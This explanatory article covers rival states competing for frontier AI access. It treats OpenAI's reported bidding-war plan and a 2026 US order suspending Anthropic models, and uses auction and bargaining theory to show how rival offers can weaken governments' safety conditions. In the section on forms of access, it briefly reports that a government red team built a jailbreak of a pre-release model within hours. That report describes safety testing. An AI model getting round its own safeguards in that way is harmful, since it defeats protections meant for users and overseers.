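# Competition between states for frontier AI access and its effect on safety conditions

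## What does it mean to auction frontier AI access between rival states?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The few companies that train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, need chips, electricity, money and legal permission, all of which governments can supply or withhold. Many governments want the models for their armed forces, security services and economies, so both sides have something to bargain with. In an auction, the extreme form of this bargaining, a developer would invite rival states to outbid one another for access. The worry for safety is that a state that insists on testing a model or limiting its use makes a less attractive offer than one that pays the same and sets no conditions.

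### The "countries plan"

The one documented proposal of this kind dates from 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit laboratory with about 60 staff. The fullest account is "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", an April 2026 *New Yorker* article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on interviews with more than a hundred people and documents from the time. Page Hedley, a policy and ethics adviser, had shown OpenAI's leaders ways to avoid an international AI arms race. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, proposed roughly the reverse, according to PC Gamer's summary of the article, *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*. His idea was to raise money by setting major powers such as China and Russia against each other, possibly in a bidding war.

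The offer was for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any cognitive task that a person can do. OpenAI did not have one, so the states would have been paying for a claim on a future system.

Hedley took the reasoning to be "It worked for nuclear weapons, why not AI?", according to the article quoted in Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*. Hedley also said the leaders did not dispute that they might be selling the most destructive technology ever invented to Vladimir Putin. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and now head of policy at its competitor Anthropic, called the plan "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding", and said it "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous". In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, yet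 all would be better off if none did. Here, each state would pay for fear of being left out, but if every state paid, none would gain an advantage over the others.

Keach Hagey of *The Wall Street Journal* gives a somewhat different version in a 2026 article on the rift between OpenAI and Anthropic, which also ran in the Greek newspaper To Vima. According to Hagey, the adviser's presentation in the fall of 2017 was about OpenAI acting as a coordinator among AI companies, and eventually between them and the US government. The presentation gave Brockman an idea for fundraising. When Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI and now Anthropic's chief executive, asked which governments would be the buyers, Brockman named the nuclear powers of the United Nations Security Council, so as not to upset the world order. Amodei thought selling AGI to Russia and China was close to treason, and considered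 quitting.

The two versions describe different sales. If all five permanent members of the Security Council can buy, none of them has to outbid the others, and the sale is closer to a subscription. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow described a sale to "the highest international bidder", which implies a single winner. Clark's remark fits either arrangement, since fear of what a rival might get would move a state to pay in both.

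OpenAI dropped the plan because employees discussed quitting over it. Hedley thought the threat of departures mattered more to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, than the risk of starting a war between great powers. It is less clear how long OpenAI considered the plan. Hagey writes that the idea was "briefly batted around", while Landymore writes that OpenAI dropped it months later.

The plan first became public in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, described it in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said several people had told him that OpenAI's leadership had planned to fund and sell AGI through a bidding war between the governments of the United States, China and Russia. He made clear that this was hearsay, since the events came before his time at the company and he had not seen the memo. Al-Sibai reported the claim in *Former OpenAI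 Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War* and asked OpenAI about it, but named witnesses and documents did not appear for almost two more years.

OpenAI calls the *New Yorker* account of the discussions "ridiculous". The company told the magazine that, at most, "ideas were batted around at a high level" about frameworks to encourage cooperation between nations. According to Marantz, it also argued that the discussions were about giving the technology to governments, not selling it. Clark and Amodei now work for a competitor, so their accounts should be discounted somewhat. But OpenAI concedes that its people discussed some arrangement with several governments, and nobody alleges that it carried the plan out. The dispute is over how serious the discussion was and whether money and rivalry were the point of it. On both questions, the contemporary documents and Hedley's testimony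 are stronger evidence than a denial made nine years later.

### What there is to sell

"Selling AI to a government" can mean at least five things, which differ greatly in what the seller can take back.

The mildest form of access is use of a model that stays on the servers of the developer or a cloud partner. The seller can end this access within hours. At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, announced that the company was switching off both models for everyone. Cloud access ended just as quickly. According to LBC, Amazon's cloud unit said that evening that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions".

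The same episode showed that access is hard to withdraw selectively. The order concerned only foreigners, but Americans lost the models too because Anthropic could not easily sort users by nationality, according to Wheatley (2026) in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*. A developer that wanted to sell one state exclusive use would face the same problem, though shutting out a foreign ministry's account is surely easier than shutting out every citizen of a country. A customer that loses access also keeps whatever the model has already produced, including any software flaws the model has found.

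Governments also value early testing, which is access to a model before release to find out what it can do and how its safeguards fail. Anthropic had the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others probe Fable 5 in the weeks before its launch. The seller can exclude a government from the next round of testing, but it cannot take back what the testers have learned, and they can learn a lot quickly. Wheatley quotes the head of the British institute's red team (the staff who attack a system to test it) as saying that "within a few hours of access" they had built a jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards.

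Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the developer. The developer can withhold the next version but can't take back a copy it has already handed over. Aschenbrenner compared the theft of a future system's weights to getting "a direct copy of the atomic bomb", and a sale would give the buyer the same weights.

A chip seller or its government can refuse the next shipment, but getting back chips already delivered ordinarily takes the owner's cooperation.

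The last case is the siting of data centres, where a developer or its partners build in a host state in return for power, land or capital. Aschenbrenner objected to building large AI clusters in the Gulf monarchies because the host could copy the weights more easily or seize the machines. In his example, if a quarter of the relevant computing capacity stood in those states and they took it, the remaining advantage would be only three to one. Even a host that did neither would gain what he called "implicit leverage", because everyone would know that it could. He did not object to Gulf states running AI products or last-generation models, but he argued that a data centre built for running models is hard to tell from one built for training them, and that its owners can connect it to others later. These were one person's forecasts in 2024, and they depend on his expectation that the clusters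 then in planning might train superintelligent systems. Even without that assumption, a developer can choose another host before construction but cannot move the data centre once it is built.

A buyer's promise about how it will use a model protects safety only to the extent that the seller can enforce it. The seller can do so throughout the contract if the model stays on its own servers, but if it hands over the weights, it has to settle all the conditions beforehand. Buyers prefer to hold the weights because nobody can then switch off their access. A week after the June order, Li (2026), in *G7 AI fight moves to who controls frontier model access*, described the dispute among the G7 countries as one over who may use the strongest systems, on what conditions, and whether governments can switch that access off. If rival states did bid against one another, they would probably bid more for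 the forms of access that nobody can switch off, which are also the forms in which conditions are hardest to enforce.

### Safety conditions, security conditions and leverage

A safety condition is a requirement on how a model is tested, secured, released or used, attached to permission, access or compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models). Both governments and developers impose such conditions. The June episode ended with a government condition. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the United States lifted its controls after Anthropic had added more safeguards. Anthropic set conditions of its own when it supplied its Claude models to the US military, refusing to let them be used for mass surveillance or to launch autonomous weapons. Its dispute with the Pentagon over those limits became public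 in February 2026.

A security condition is narrower, requiring only that chips or models not reach a barred party. The directive of 12 June was a security condition on its face, since it barred foreign nationals and set no rules for how the models should behave. The US Commerce Department has long imposed another on makers of chips and chip-making equipment. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it can privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence to deal with particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* judges this power the most likely legal basis for the June order as well, though the government has not published the text. It also calls the breadth of the order unprecedented.

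Security conditions and safety conditions are easy to confuse, partly because governments use one to enforce the other. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said that the White House had first asked Amodei to patch Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that Amodei had declined. Anthropic disputed the government's view of the danger and said that other public models could do the same things. If Sacks is right about the sequence, the government made a safety demand, enforced it with a security order, and withdrew the order once better safeguards were in place. Most export-control terms don't serve a safety purpose in this way. A chip deal can keep every chip out of China without restricting how the buyer tests or uses the models that run on them, so strict security terms are poor evidence that a deal still includes safety terms.

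How much a government can get from a developer depends on its leverage, meaning the compliance cost it can impose before the developer prefers to walk away. In an invented example, a deal with one government is worth $10 billion to a developer before the cost of any conditions, and the best deal it can get elsewhere (its outside option) is worth $7 billion. The government can then impose conditions costing up to $3 billion. If the developer had no other offer, the limit would be $10 billion. These costs are often commercial. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to help catch jailbreaks, which it says "carries real costs for us with customers", and many users have complained that the model's safeguards are too broad.

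### Three bargaining situations

The countries plan is the pure case of a developer facing several governments. The developer gains from their rivalry, which puts at risk the conditions those governments would have liked to impose. It doesn't need to hold a formal auction to benefit, because a believable alternative is enough. The obstacle is its home state, the state whose law governs it, which for frontier developers is currently chiefly the United States or China. That obstacle was mostly theoretical in 2017 but had become real by the summer of 2026. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Li (2026), in *AI's new gatekeepers*, found Washington and Beijing tightening control over frontier models. An American company that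 tried to sell its best model to Moscow today would need to get past the US government, which has already shut down two models in one evening.

A single buyer state can also face several suppliers. The buyer then has the alternatives, and the conditions at risk are those of the suppliers or their home states. For example, the standard argument for selling AI infrastructure to the Gulf is that if American firms will not build there, the money will go to China. Aschenbrenner granted the argument some merit and favoured sharing some of AI's benefits with such states. But he also distrusted it, because he associated the pitch "if you don't do this, China will do it" with the bidding war, and because he thought the United Arab Emirates, which had money but no leading laboratory and was under chip export controls, could not compete alone. His suspicion is useful because a buyer's threat to go elsewhere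 may be a bluff, and sometimes the seller profits from repeating it.

A government can also pit its own companies against each other. After Anthropic held to its two limits, the Pentagon labelled it a national security risk, President Trump barred federal agencies from using its tools, and OpenAI quickly made a deal to take its place. This shows that a single developer's refusal does little to hinder a buyer that has another supplier available. It does not prove that the terms weakened, because a new supplier can keep the old one's conditions, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had publicly endorsed Anthropic's limits even while negotiating for the contract.

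In the remaining situation, a home state trades its own permission. It relaxes an existing control, such as a licence requirement for advanced chips, in exchange for revenue, investment or a concession in an unrelated negotiation. This requires no rival bidder or threat to leave, only a government that prefers what it gets to the control it relaxes. The government also traded permission when Fable 5 returned, but it did so in exchange for safeguards and so gained a condition on access, whereas a government that accepts money gives one up.

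The three situations call for different remedies. If governments agree on common terms, a developer cannot get better ones by going elsewhere, and the same is true for a buyer if suppliers agree. Neither agreement helps much when a home state is trading away its own rule, because the pressure does not come from outside. A single deal can also involve more than one of these situations, as when a Gulf state hints that it could turn to Chinese suppliers while offering Washington investment.

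There is no known open auction of a frontier model between rival powers. The countries plan was never carried out, and OpenAI had no such model to sell when its leaders discussed it. Evidence on how an auction would affect safety conditions must therefore come from weaker and partial forms of competition, such as arms exporters competing for one customer, governments trading chip licences for other things, and allies asking for models that another state controls. Each lacks some part of the auction that Brockman is said to have had in mind, usually great powers bidding against each other for the same system.

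## Why might a state pay to keep AI from a rival?

A state that loses an auction for a weapon can end up worse off than if it had not bid, because a rival may now have the weapon. Textbook auction theory assumes this doesn't happen, which is reasonable for a painting. Economists call such effects externalities, meaning gains or losses that a sale causes to someone who is neither its buyer nor its seller. An AI developer can profit from them by threatening to supply a state's rival, which lets it charge that state more for the model. It may earn most by charging both states and supplying neither.

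### Ukraine's missiles and Spain's tungsten

*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) starts from the breakup of the Soviet Union, which left Ukraine with 176 intercontinental missiles. By one estimate, a working arsenal would have cost Ukraine more than $5 billion a year. Neither the United States nor Russia had any use for the missiles, but both feared that weapons or fissile material would spread to other countries, and both paid Ukraine to disarm. In 1994 the United States gave $350 million in economic aid and $350 million towards dismantling, and President Clinton added another $200 million. Jehiel and colleagues put Russia's contribution at about $900 million of cancelled debt. They also describe a case in which the United States lifted an embargo on satellite exports to China in return for China's agreement not to sell two types of missile to Arab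 countries.

Part of the money paid to Ukraine covered the cost of dismantling the missiles, and Ukraine had its own good reasons to get rid of an arsenal it could hardly afford. The payments therefore don't measure only how much other states feared the weapons. The case also inspired the theory, so it can't be used to test it.

The United States gave a clearer example of paying to deny a rival in the Second World War, when it bought Spanish tungsten ore on the open market to keep it from Germany, which needed tungsten for machine tools and armour-piercing shells. According to *A Wolfram in Sheep's Clothing* (Caruana and Rockoff, 2003), Germany paid more and used less as a result, and the income gave Spain a reason to stay neutral. The campaign worked partly because Spanish output did not rise much when the price did. A state could not buy up the supply of an AI model in this way, because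 the developer can make another copy at once. It would have to pay the developer to promise not to supply anyone else.

### What refusing costs

In Jehiel and colleagues' model, one seller has a single indivisible good, and several buyers want it or fear another buyer getting it. Each buyer assigns a value to owning the good and a separate loss to each other buyer getting it, so it can lose less if a friend gets the good than if an enemy does. If nobody gets the good, everyone's payoff is zero.

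The seller announces a scheme, and each buyer then accepts or refuses. The seller cannot take money from a buyer that refuses, but refusing doesn't protect that buyer from what the others do with the good. The seller can therefore threaten that if a buyer refuses, the good will go to whichever other buyer it fears most. Each buyer will then pay up to the difference between how well off it would be under the deal and how well off it would be if the threat were carried out.

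If the seller knows everyone's values and losses, the most it can earn is

R = Σ aᵢ + max{0, maxᵢ (vᵢ − Hᵢ)}

Here aᵢ is the most that buyer i could lose from someone else's purchase, vᵢ is the good's value to buyer i, and Hᵢ is the total loss to the other buyers if i gets it. The seller collects aᵢ from every buyer whatever the outcome, and sells the good only if its value to some buyer exceeds the total loss to the others.

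### Two states and one developer

In this example with invented numbers, two rival states, A and B, can get a model from only one developer. Access is worth v = 10 to each state, and each loses h = 30 if its rival has access. Both believe the developer's threat to supply the model to the other if one refuses its terms. A state that refuses alone therefore ends up at −30, so each will accept any deal that leaves it at −30 or better.

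Suppose the developer offers to supply nobody in return for payment. If both states accept, each has a payoff of zero before paying, which is 30 more than it would get by refusing. Each will therefore pay up to 30, and the developer earns 2h = 60.

If the seller sells to A alone, A gains 10 and avoids a loss of 30, so A will pay up to v + h = 40. B pays nothing, because A gets the model whatever B does. The seller can get this price without making a special threat. In an auction that is certain to end in a sale, B will get the model if A doesn't outbid it, so A has to pay about 40 to win.

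The developer could also sell to both states, an option Jehiel and colleagues leave out because their good can go to only one buyer. Each state would gain 10 from its own access and lose 30 from its rival's, a net loss of 20 before paying. A state that refused alone would lose 30, so each will pay v = 10 to take part, and the developer earns 2v = 20.

Supplying nobody brings in more than an exclusive sale when 2h is greater than v + h, or simply when h is greater than v. The formula gives the same answer, because the two worst fears add up to 60 and a sale would add nothing (10 − 30 is negative). If h were smaller than v, selling to both states would bring in the most. An exclusive sale is never the best choice when the two states are identical, but it can be when one values access far more than the other. If access were worth 50 to A and 10 to B, selling to A alone would bring in 80, while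 supplying both or neither would bring in 60.

After paying, each state ends up at −30 in all three original cases. The developer takes everything above that floor, so it does best by choosing whatever is least bad for the two states together. The result is efficient in the narrow sense that nobody gets a model that would do more harm than good. But it also looks a lot like a protection racket, because the states have paid 60 for the situation they would have been in if the developer had never existed.

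States hide what access is worth to them and what they would do with it. Jehiel and colleagues study a case with two buyers, each of whom privately knows what the good is worth to it and how much harm it would cause the other by owning it. Both numbers are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller's best scheme sells only if the higher value exceeds 3/4, compared with 1/2 when buyers do no harm to each other, so the good stays unsold 9/16 of the time. Even a buyer with no chance of getting the good pays 3/8, and the seller earns about 1.11 on average, more than the good could be worth to either buyer.

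However, the seller can't make the sale depend on how much harm a particular buyer would cause others. That harm doesn't change what the buyer will pay, so no set of prices gives the buyer a reason to reveal it. The seller can go only by the average harm, so it will sometimes sell to a buyer who is willing to pay a lot but is far more dangerous than average. To avoid this, a developer would need to investigate its customers or restrict what they do.

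### Adding a safety condition

Now suppose the developer has to sell to exactly one state, perhaps because nobody trusts the developer to keep the model to itself. Each state will bid up to 40. State A insists that the developer test the model for dangerous abilities and fix what it finds, which would cost the developer 6. State B sets no such condition. A's best bid is worth 40 − 6 = 34 to the developer and B's is worth 40, so the developer sells to B and doesn't do the testing.

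Who keeps the saving of 6 depends on how the developer sells. In open bidding, B can beat an offer worth 34 by paying slightly more, so it keeps nearly all of the saving. If the developer can set the price, it charges B the full 40 and keeps the saving.

If both states insist on testing, neither has an advantage and the condition survives. The winner pays 40, and the developer spends 6 of it on the tests. But either state could quietly drop the demand to make its bid worth 40 to the developer again, and a state that loses the auction loses 30. The example shows why states would need to hold each other to common terms, but not whether they can.

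A can sometimes win alone if it is worried enough about what a careless rival would do. Suppose an untested model in B's hands would cost A 37 instead of 30. A would then bid up to 47, which is worth 41 to the developer after the tests and would beat B's 40. So intense rivalry doesn't always remove safety conditions, but it does when a state fears its rival having the model much more than it fears its rival having an unsafe one.

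Conditions on use can reduce the fear that the developer is charging for. If every sale came with an enforceable ban on using the model against the other state, and this cut h from 30 to 15, the developer could earn only 30 by supplying nobody and 25 from an exclusive sale. A developer whose income came from its customers' fear of each other would therefore have a financial reason to oppose such a ban. Security conditions would probably meet less opposition. A state that has paid 30 to keep a model from its rival gets nothing for the money if the rival steals the weights, so it would want them well guarded.

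### Staying out of the auction

A state that refuses is worse off in these examples because the developer has arranged to punish refusal. *Strategic Nonparticipation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1996) showed that a buyer can gain by staying away from an ordinary auction, where the seller makes no such arrangement.

Suppose two allies, A and B, have no use for a model, but each would lose 30 if a third state, C, got it. Access is worth 10 to C. Either ally can shut C out by paying a little over 10, and would rather do that than lose 30, but would much prefer that the other paid. If A can convince B that it will stay out of the bidding, B will buy the model and A will get the same protection for nothing. *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2005) uses a case of this form to show that it cannot be certain that all three buyers will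 take part, because at least one of the threatened buyers would do better to stay out.

The seller's income then depends on what it can threaten and whom it can charge. The ordinary auction brings in about 10. If the seller can threaten each ally with a sale to C, it gets 30 when it can charge only the winner and 60 when it can charge both allies.

A bidder can also change who wins by staying out. In the early 1990s the French food group BSN was competing with Italy's Agnelli group for control of Perrier, the mineral-water company. BSN withdrew and backed a third bidder, Nestlé, because it feared the Agnellis more. As Jehiel and Moldovanu interpret the episode, BSN expected to lose, and its presence only made the Agnellis bid more aggressively. The other bidders had to know that BSN could not come back, so a low bid would not have been enough. BSN made this clear by selling its own Perrier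 shares to Nestlé. A state would need an equally visible way to commit to staying out, such as letting a deadline for bids pass.

States' expectations about who will win can also change the price a lot. Suppose access is worth 10 to each of three states. A and B would each lose 30 if the other won but only 5 if C did, and C would lose 20 if either of them won. If A and B expect to bid against each other, the price rises to about 40. If they expect C to win, C gets access for about 15. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that no state gains by changing its bid alone. But when states can decide beforehand whether to enter, only the cheaper outcome remains an equilibrium, because A or B would rather stay out than bid against the other.

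Laboratory subjects do some of this, though less than the theory predicts. *Theoretical and Experimental Analysis of Auctions with Negative Externalities* (Hu, Kagel and colleagues, 2013) tested auctions in which two ordinary bidders each lost 70 points if a third, the "entrant", won an item worth up to 100. When the price rose in the open and everyone could see who had dropped out, the ordinary bidders often left early and let the other one stop the entrant. With sealed bids they could not coordinate this way, and they bid more aggressively. The seller earned more from the sealed auctions, and the entrant won more of them. The open auction's rules may have encouraged early exits, since bidders had to compete for the right to drop out at a price of zero. *An Experimental Study of Auctions with Externalities* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that failures to coordinate were more common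 than free riding. For states in a real auction, secret bidding is the worrying case because the developer earns more and the feared rival is more likely to win.

### When states can pay each other

If the states in the two-state example agreed that neither would deal with the developer, each would be at zero instead of −30, saving 60 in total. The agreement is fragile if they can't pay each other, because once B has stayed out, the developer can sell to A for slightly less than 10, which leaves A a little better off and B worse off by 30.

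Side payments between the states could fix this, because A gains at most 10 by defecting and B would pay up to 30 to prevent it. Jehiel and colleagues find that buyers can always improve on the seller's scheme by agreeing on side payments, unless one buyer values the good enormously. But they also find that a seller who can foresee the agreement can design a scheme that tempts some of the members to break it.

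Jehiel and Moldovanu proved a stronger result in the nonparticipation paper. They let any group of buyers, with or without the seller, make any deal, including payments in any direction, and asked which deals would last. In the two-state example, none does. Suppose the states are paying the developer to supply nobody. They would do better to promise each other not to buy and pay the developer nothing. But then the developer can offer A access for 5, and both gain. B would pay more than their combined gain to stop that sale, which returns the states to paying for nobody to be supplied. A stable deal would require access to be worth at least 60 to one of the states instead of 10. That state could then pay the developer at least 30 and still gain at least 30, so its rival, with only 30 to lose, could not afford to buy off either the state or the developer.

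This result shows that money alone won't stabilise agreements between states, but it concerns only deals that any group can abandon without penalty. Agreements might still hold between states that could detect and punish a breach. Jehiel and colleagues found it hard to imagine the United States paying Middle Eastern countries not to buy fissile material. Offering to pay rivals not to buy AI would also give every state a reason to pose as a buyer.

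### How well frontier models fit the theory

A developer can sell the same model to A and then to B, which it could not do with a nuclear missile, and this undermines an exclusive sale. Once A has paid 40, B has already lost 30 from A's access, but its own access is still worth 10. The developer can therefore gain by selling B a copy for 10, which makes A lose 30 too. If A expects this, it will treat B's access as certain and offer only 10. Both states then buy at 10, the developer earns 20 instead of 60, and each state is worse off than if neither had bought. Jack Clark saw this prisoner's dilemma in the countries plan.

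Buyers with a copy of the weights could also resell them. Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun (2020), in *Reselling Information*, found that once a single buyer has a piece of information, its price falls towards zero, because neither the original seller nor that buyer can commit not to sell it again. They leave out the harm that buyers do one another, which here gives A a strong reason not to sell to B, since it could get at most 10 for the weights and would lose 30. But A might still sell to a third state that it doesn't fear, and that state might sell to B. Jehiel and Moldovanu (1999), in *Resale Markets and the Assignment of Property Rights*, showed that free resale can make the first owner irrelevant to who ends up with a good, even one that nobody can copy. Giving the weights to a trustworthy state is therefore not enough unless someone also controls what happens to them next.

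Ali and colleagues find one way for the seller to avoid this problem, which is to collect payment from all the buyers before releasing anything. A developer that raised money from several governments for a system it had not yet built would be doing much the same.

The developer's promise to supply nobody is harder to believe than Ukraine's was. Ukraine could destroy its missiles, but a developer that deleted its weights would still know how to train the model again, and would presumably want to keep using it at home. Paying in instalments would help. Suppose each state pays 30 a year for the developer to withhold the model from both. The developer could take the 60, secretly sell each state access for 10, and make 80 that year. If the states found out and then paid only for access, it would earn 20 a year from then on. Cheating would gain it 20 once and lose it 40 in every later year, so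 it should keep its word unless it values next year's income at less than a third of this year's. This holds only if the states can detect a secret sale, and a developer short of cash may not be thinking about next year's income.

*Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment* (2025) models a seller whose product costs almost nothing to copy. In the model, the seller can regain bargaining power even though it can't fully commit to its promises. But the model has only one buyer, and the difficulty here comes from having two.

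A developer that meters access to a model on its own servers can keep enforcing limits after the sale, which an arms seller cannot do. Jehiel and colleagues, by contrast, assumed that no contract could limit the harm once the good had changed hands. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider selling to competing firms. In this model, a fee for each token (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) leads customers to use less, while a flat subscription leaves their use unchanged. The provider may also spend too little on safety, because it doesn't receive the full benefit. The safety result covers everyday failures such as toxic output or bad advice, not catastrophic risks, so it is at most weak evidence about sales to states.

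Competition from other developers reduces what a developer can charge for withholding its model. If B can get an equally good model elsewhere, A gains nothing by paying this developer to refuse B. If other suppliers' models already provide 70 per cent of both the benefit and the harm, v falls to 3 and h to 9, and the developer can charge only 18, rather than 60, for supplying nobody. On this logic, a developer can charge states for keeping AI from their rivals only while it is clearly ahead of other developers. *Selling Information in Competitive Environments* (Bonatti, Dahleh and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion about firms that buy data. The seller earns more when its customers compete fiercely, because it can threaten to inform only their rivals. But what customers already know limits what the seller can charge, and some pay nothing.

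Coercion is probably the largest difference between the theory and the AI case. Jehiel and colleagues assume that the seller can't force buyers to take part, and they never consider a buyer that can force the seller, as a developer's home state can. If A is the home state and bans sales to B, A no longer has to pay to keep the model from B, and it would pay at most 10 for its own access. The developer's income falls from 60 to 10 at best. Washington's June 2026 order against foreign access to Anthropic's models likewise relied on a directive instead of payment.

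Coercion is less dependable when the seller is a sovereign state. The United States cut off Spain's oil in early 1944 to stop its tungsten exports to Germany. Caruana and Rockoff (2001), in an earlier version of their study, judged that the embargo did not fully succeed, even though Germany was by then retreating on every front. A foreign government that wants an American developer to withhold a model is in an even weaker position, because it would have to pay the developer or offer Washington something in return.

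## When does an alternative deal weaken a government's safety conditions?

A government that cannot force a developer to accept safety conditions has to bargain for them, and a rival government's offer can weaken its position. Economists have two ways of calculating the size of this effect. In the first, an offer changes nothing if the developer would never take it up. In the second, any improvement in the developer's alternatives reduces the government's share, though by less than the full improvement.

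### Two ways to count a rival offer

Suppose a deal would produce a total gain of 100 for a state and a developer. The state can take its share as money or as safety conditions that cost the developer money. If neither has another offer and both are equally patient, bargaining theory predicts that each will get about 50. This prediction comes from Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, in which two parties take turns making offers and every refusal delays the gain. Each party accepts any offer at least as good as what it would get by refusing and making a counter-offer later. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) gives the first proposer's share as 1/(1 + δ), where δ is the fraction of the gain's value that remains after one round of delay. If δ is 0.9, the first proposer gets about 53. As the rounds get shorter, δ approaches 1 and the split approaches 50 each.

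Now suppose a second state offers the developer a deal worth 40. The first state knows the developer would lose 10 by taking it, so a threat to leave is not credible and the developer still gets 50. If the second offer is worth 60, the developer would leave rather than accept 50. The first state must raise the developer's share to 60, but it has no reason to offer more. Economists call this the outside option principle.

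The other method treats the second offer as already the developer's and splits only what is left evenly. An offer of 40 leaves 60, so the developer gets 40 + 30 = 70. An offer of 60 gives it 60 + 20 = 80. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe this method as common in models of wage negotiations.

They argue that the second method suits income a party receives during the dispute, such as a striker's temporary earnings. For example, a developer might set aside computing capacity for a government and be able to rent it out until the two agree. Even a modest rent would then give the developer more bargaining power, whereas a modest offer that it could accept only by abandoning the talks would give it none.

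*An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the two predictions on people bargaining in a laboratory. Players could leave for an outside option only when answering an offer. The outside option principle predicted the deals well compared with the conventional method. Options made little difference unless a player would have done better by leaving.

Brekke, Ciccone and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with more extreme options in *Reference points in sequential bargaining*. In this part of the study, 136 students bargained in pairs over 80 units, which shrank by 10 per cent each round. Each student held an option worth 20 or 60 units. If the responder (the person answering an offer) left, the proposer got nothing. When both held 20, responders ended with 47 or 48 per cent on average, close to an even split. Responders with 60 ended with 70 to 75 per cent, close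 to the value of their option. If responders had received their option plus half of the rest, they would have ended with about 63 and 88 per cent respectively.

The principle predicted poorly in one case. A responder with an option of 20 who faced a proposer with an option of 60 should have ended with about a quarter, but the averages were 42 and 52 per cent. The proposer could not leave until the roles switched and risked getting nothing in the meantime, which may explain the generosity. Walkouts were also more common than the theory predicts. They ended 26 per cent of the games when chance decided who held which option, and 41 per cent when the students had earned their options in a contest.

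Other experiments support the theory less well. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, found that its predictions mostly failed, partly because players without an outside option demanded more than it predicted. Zwick and Mak review the dispute in *Gaming with Fairness* and conclude that neither side has won, with most settlements falling between the theoretical prediction and an equal split. They also describe an experiment in which players could quit and receive nothing, a threat that no self-interested player would carry out. Players quit in only 4 of 108 games. Yet when the stronger player moved first, the upper quartile of its opening demands was $14 out of $20 with the quit option and $18 without it.

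So a developer may get something by threatening to leave even when both sides know that leaving would hurt the developer. But governments employ people to assess whether threats are real, and they have more at stake than students dividing $20. The outside option principle is the better starting point for governments, with some allowance for bluffing.

The developer has to negotiate a rival state's offer, so its terms aren't fixed in advance. Abreu and Manea (2025), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, model a seller who can bargain with two buyers in turn. If the first buyer values the good at 100, the standard prediction is a price of 50 when the second values it at 40, and 60 when the second values it at 60. These prices match the results for fixed offers, but the prediction assumes that nobody's behaviour depends on how earlier talks went. Without that assumption,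 any price from 50 to 100 is possible when the second buyer values the good at 60. The price can stay at 50 if everyone expects the seller to return to the same buyer after each failed round. It can approach 100 if the first buyer's refusal would delay the deal by sending the seller into long, fruitless talks with the other buyer. A government therefore needs to know how likely the developer is to open serious talks elsewhere, as well as what the other state would pay.

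### The most a state can impose

When a government writes its conditions into law, it announces terms and the developer complies or leaves, with no exchange of offers. The government can then tighten those terms until leaving is as attractive to the developer as staying.

Let S be what staying is worth to the developer before any conditions, A the value of its best alternative, M the cost of moving, and C the cost of complying. The developer stays if

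S − C ≥ A − M

and the largest compliance cost that the state can impose is therefore

C = S − A + M

The developer can also close the business, so C cannot exceed S. The $3 billion limit in the earlier example of a $10 billion deal left out the cost of moving. If moving cost $2 billion, the limit would be $5 billion.

For the deal worth 100, with no cost of moving, the two bargaining predictions and the limit compare as follows:

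| Developer's outside option | Developer's share if the option counts only when it is better | Developer's share if the parties split the rest | Most the state can impose by law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 40 | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| 60 | 60 | 80 | 40 |

An alternative deal can weaken safety conditions when the government's total demands are already near the legal limit. A rival offer of 40 lowers that limit from 100 to 60, which makes no difference to a government that asks for 50, or to one that asks only for safety tests costing 6. But a government also uses its leverage to get taxes, jobs, investment and security conditions. If those cost the developer 35 and the limit falls to 40, adding the tests brings the total to 41, so the government must give something up. Whether it gives up the tests depends on how much it cares about them.

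Chips affect all three terms. Ample computing capacity in a state makes staying there more valuable, a shortage of chips elsewhere makes the alternative less valuable, and export rules can make it costly or impossible to take chips along. The United States has an advantage on the first two. According to a June 2026 report by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to contain less computing power than the single Amazon–Anthropic cluster at New Carlisle, Indiana. Carnegie also calls the American lead fragile, because limited grid capacity, permits and political opposition are holding projects back while Gulf states advertise their energy and capital. These obstacles lower S, and the Gulf offers raise A.

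Staff mostly affect the cost of moving. Some researchers will not emigrate, and others will resign over the company's choice of country, as OpenAI's employees discussed doing over the countries plan. Capital markets raise S if investors at home will finance a developer more cheaply than anyone else. A foreign government with a large investment fund can offset that advantage by paying for the move.

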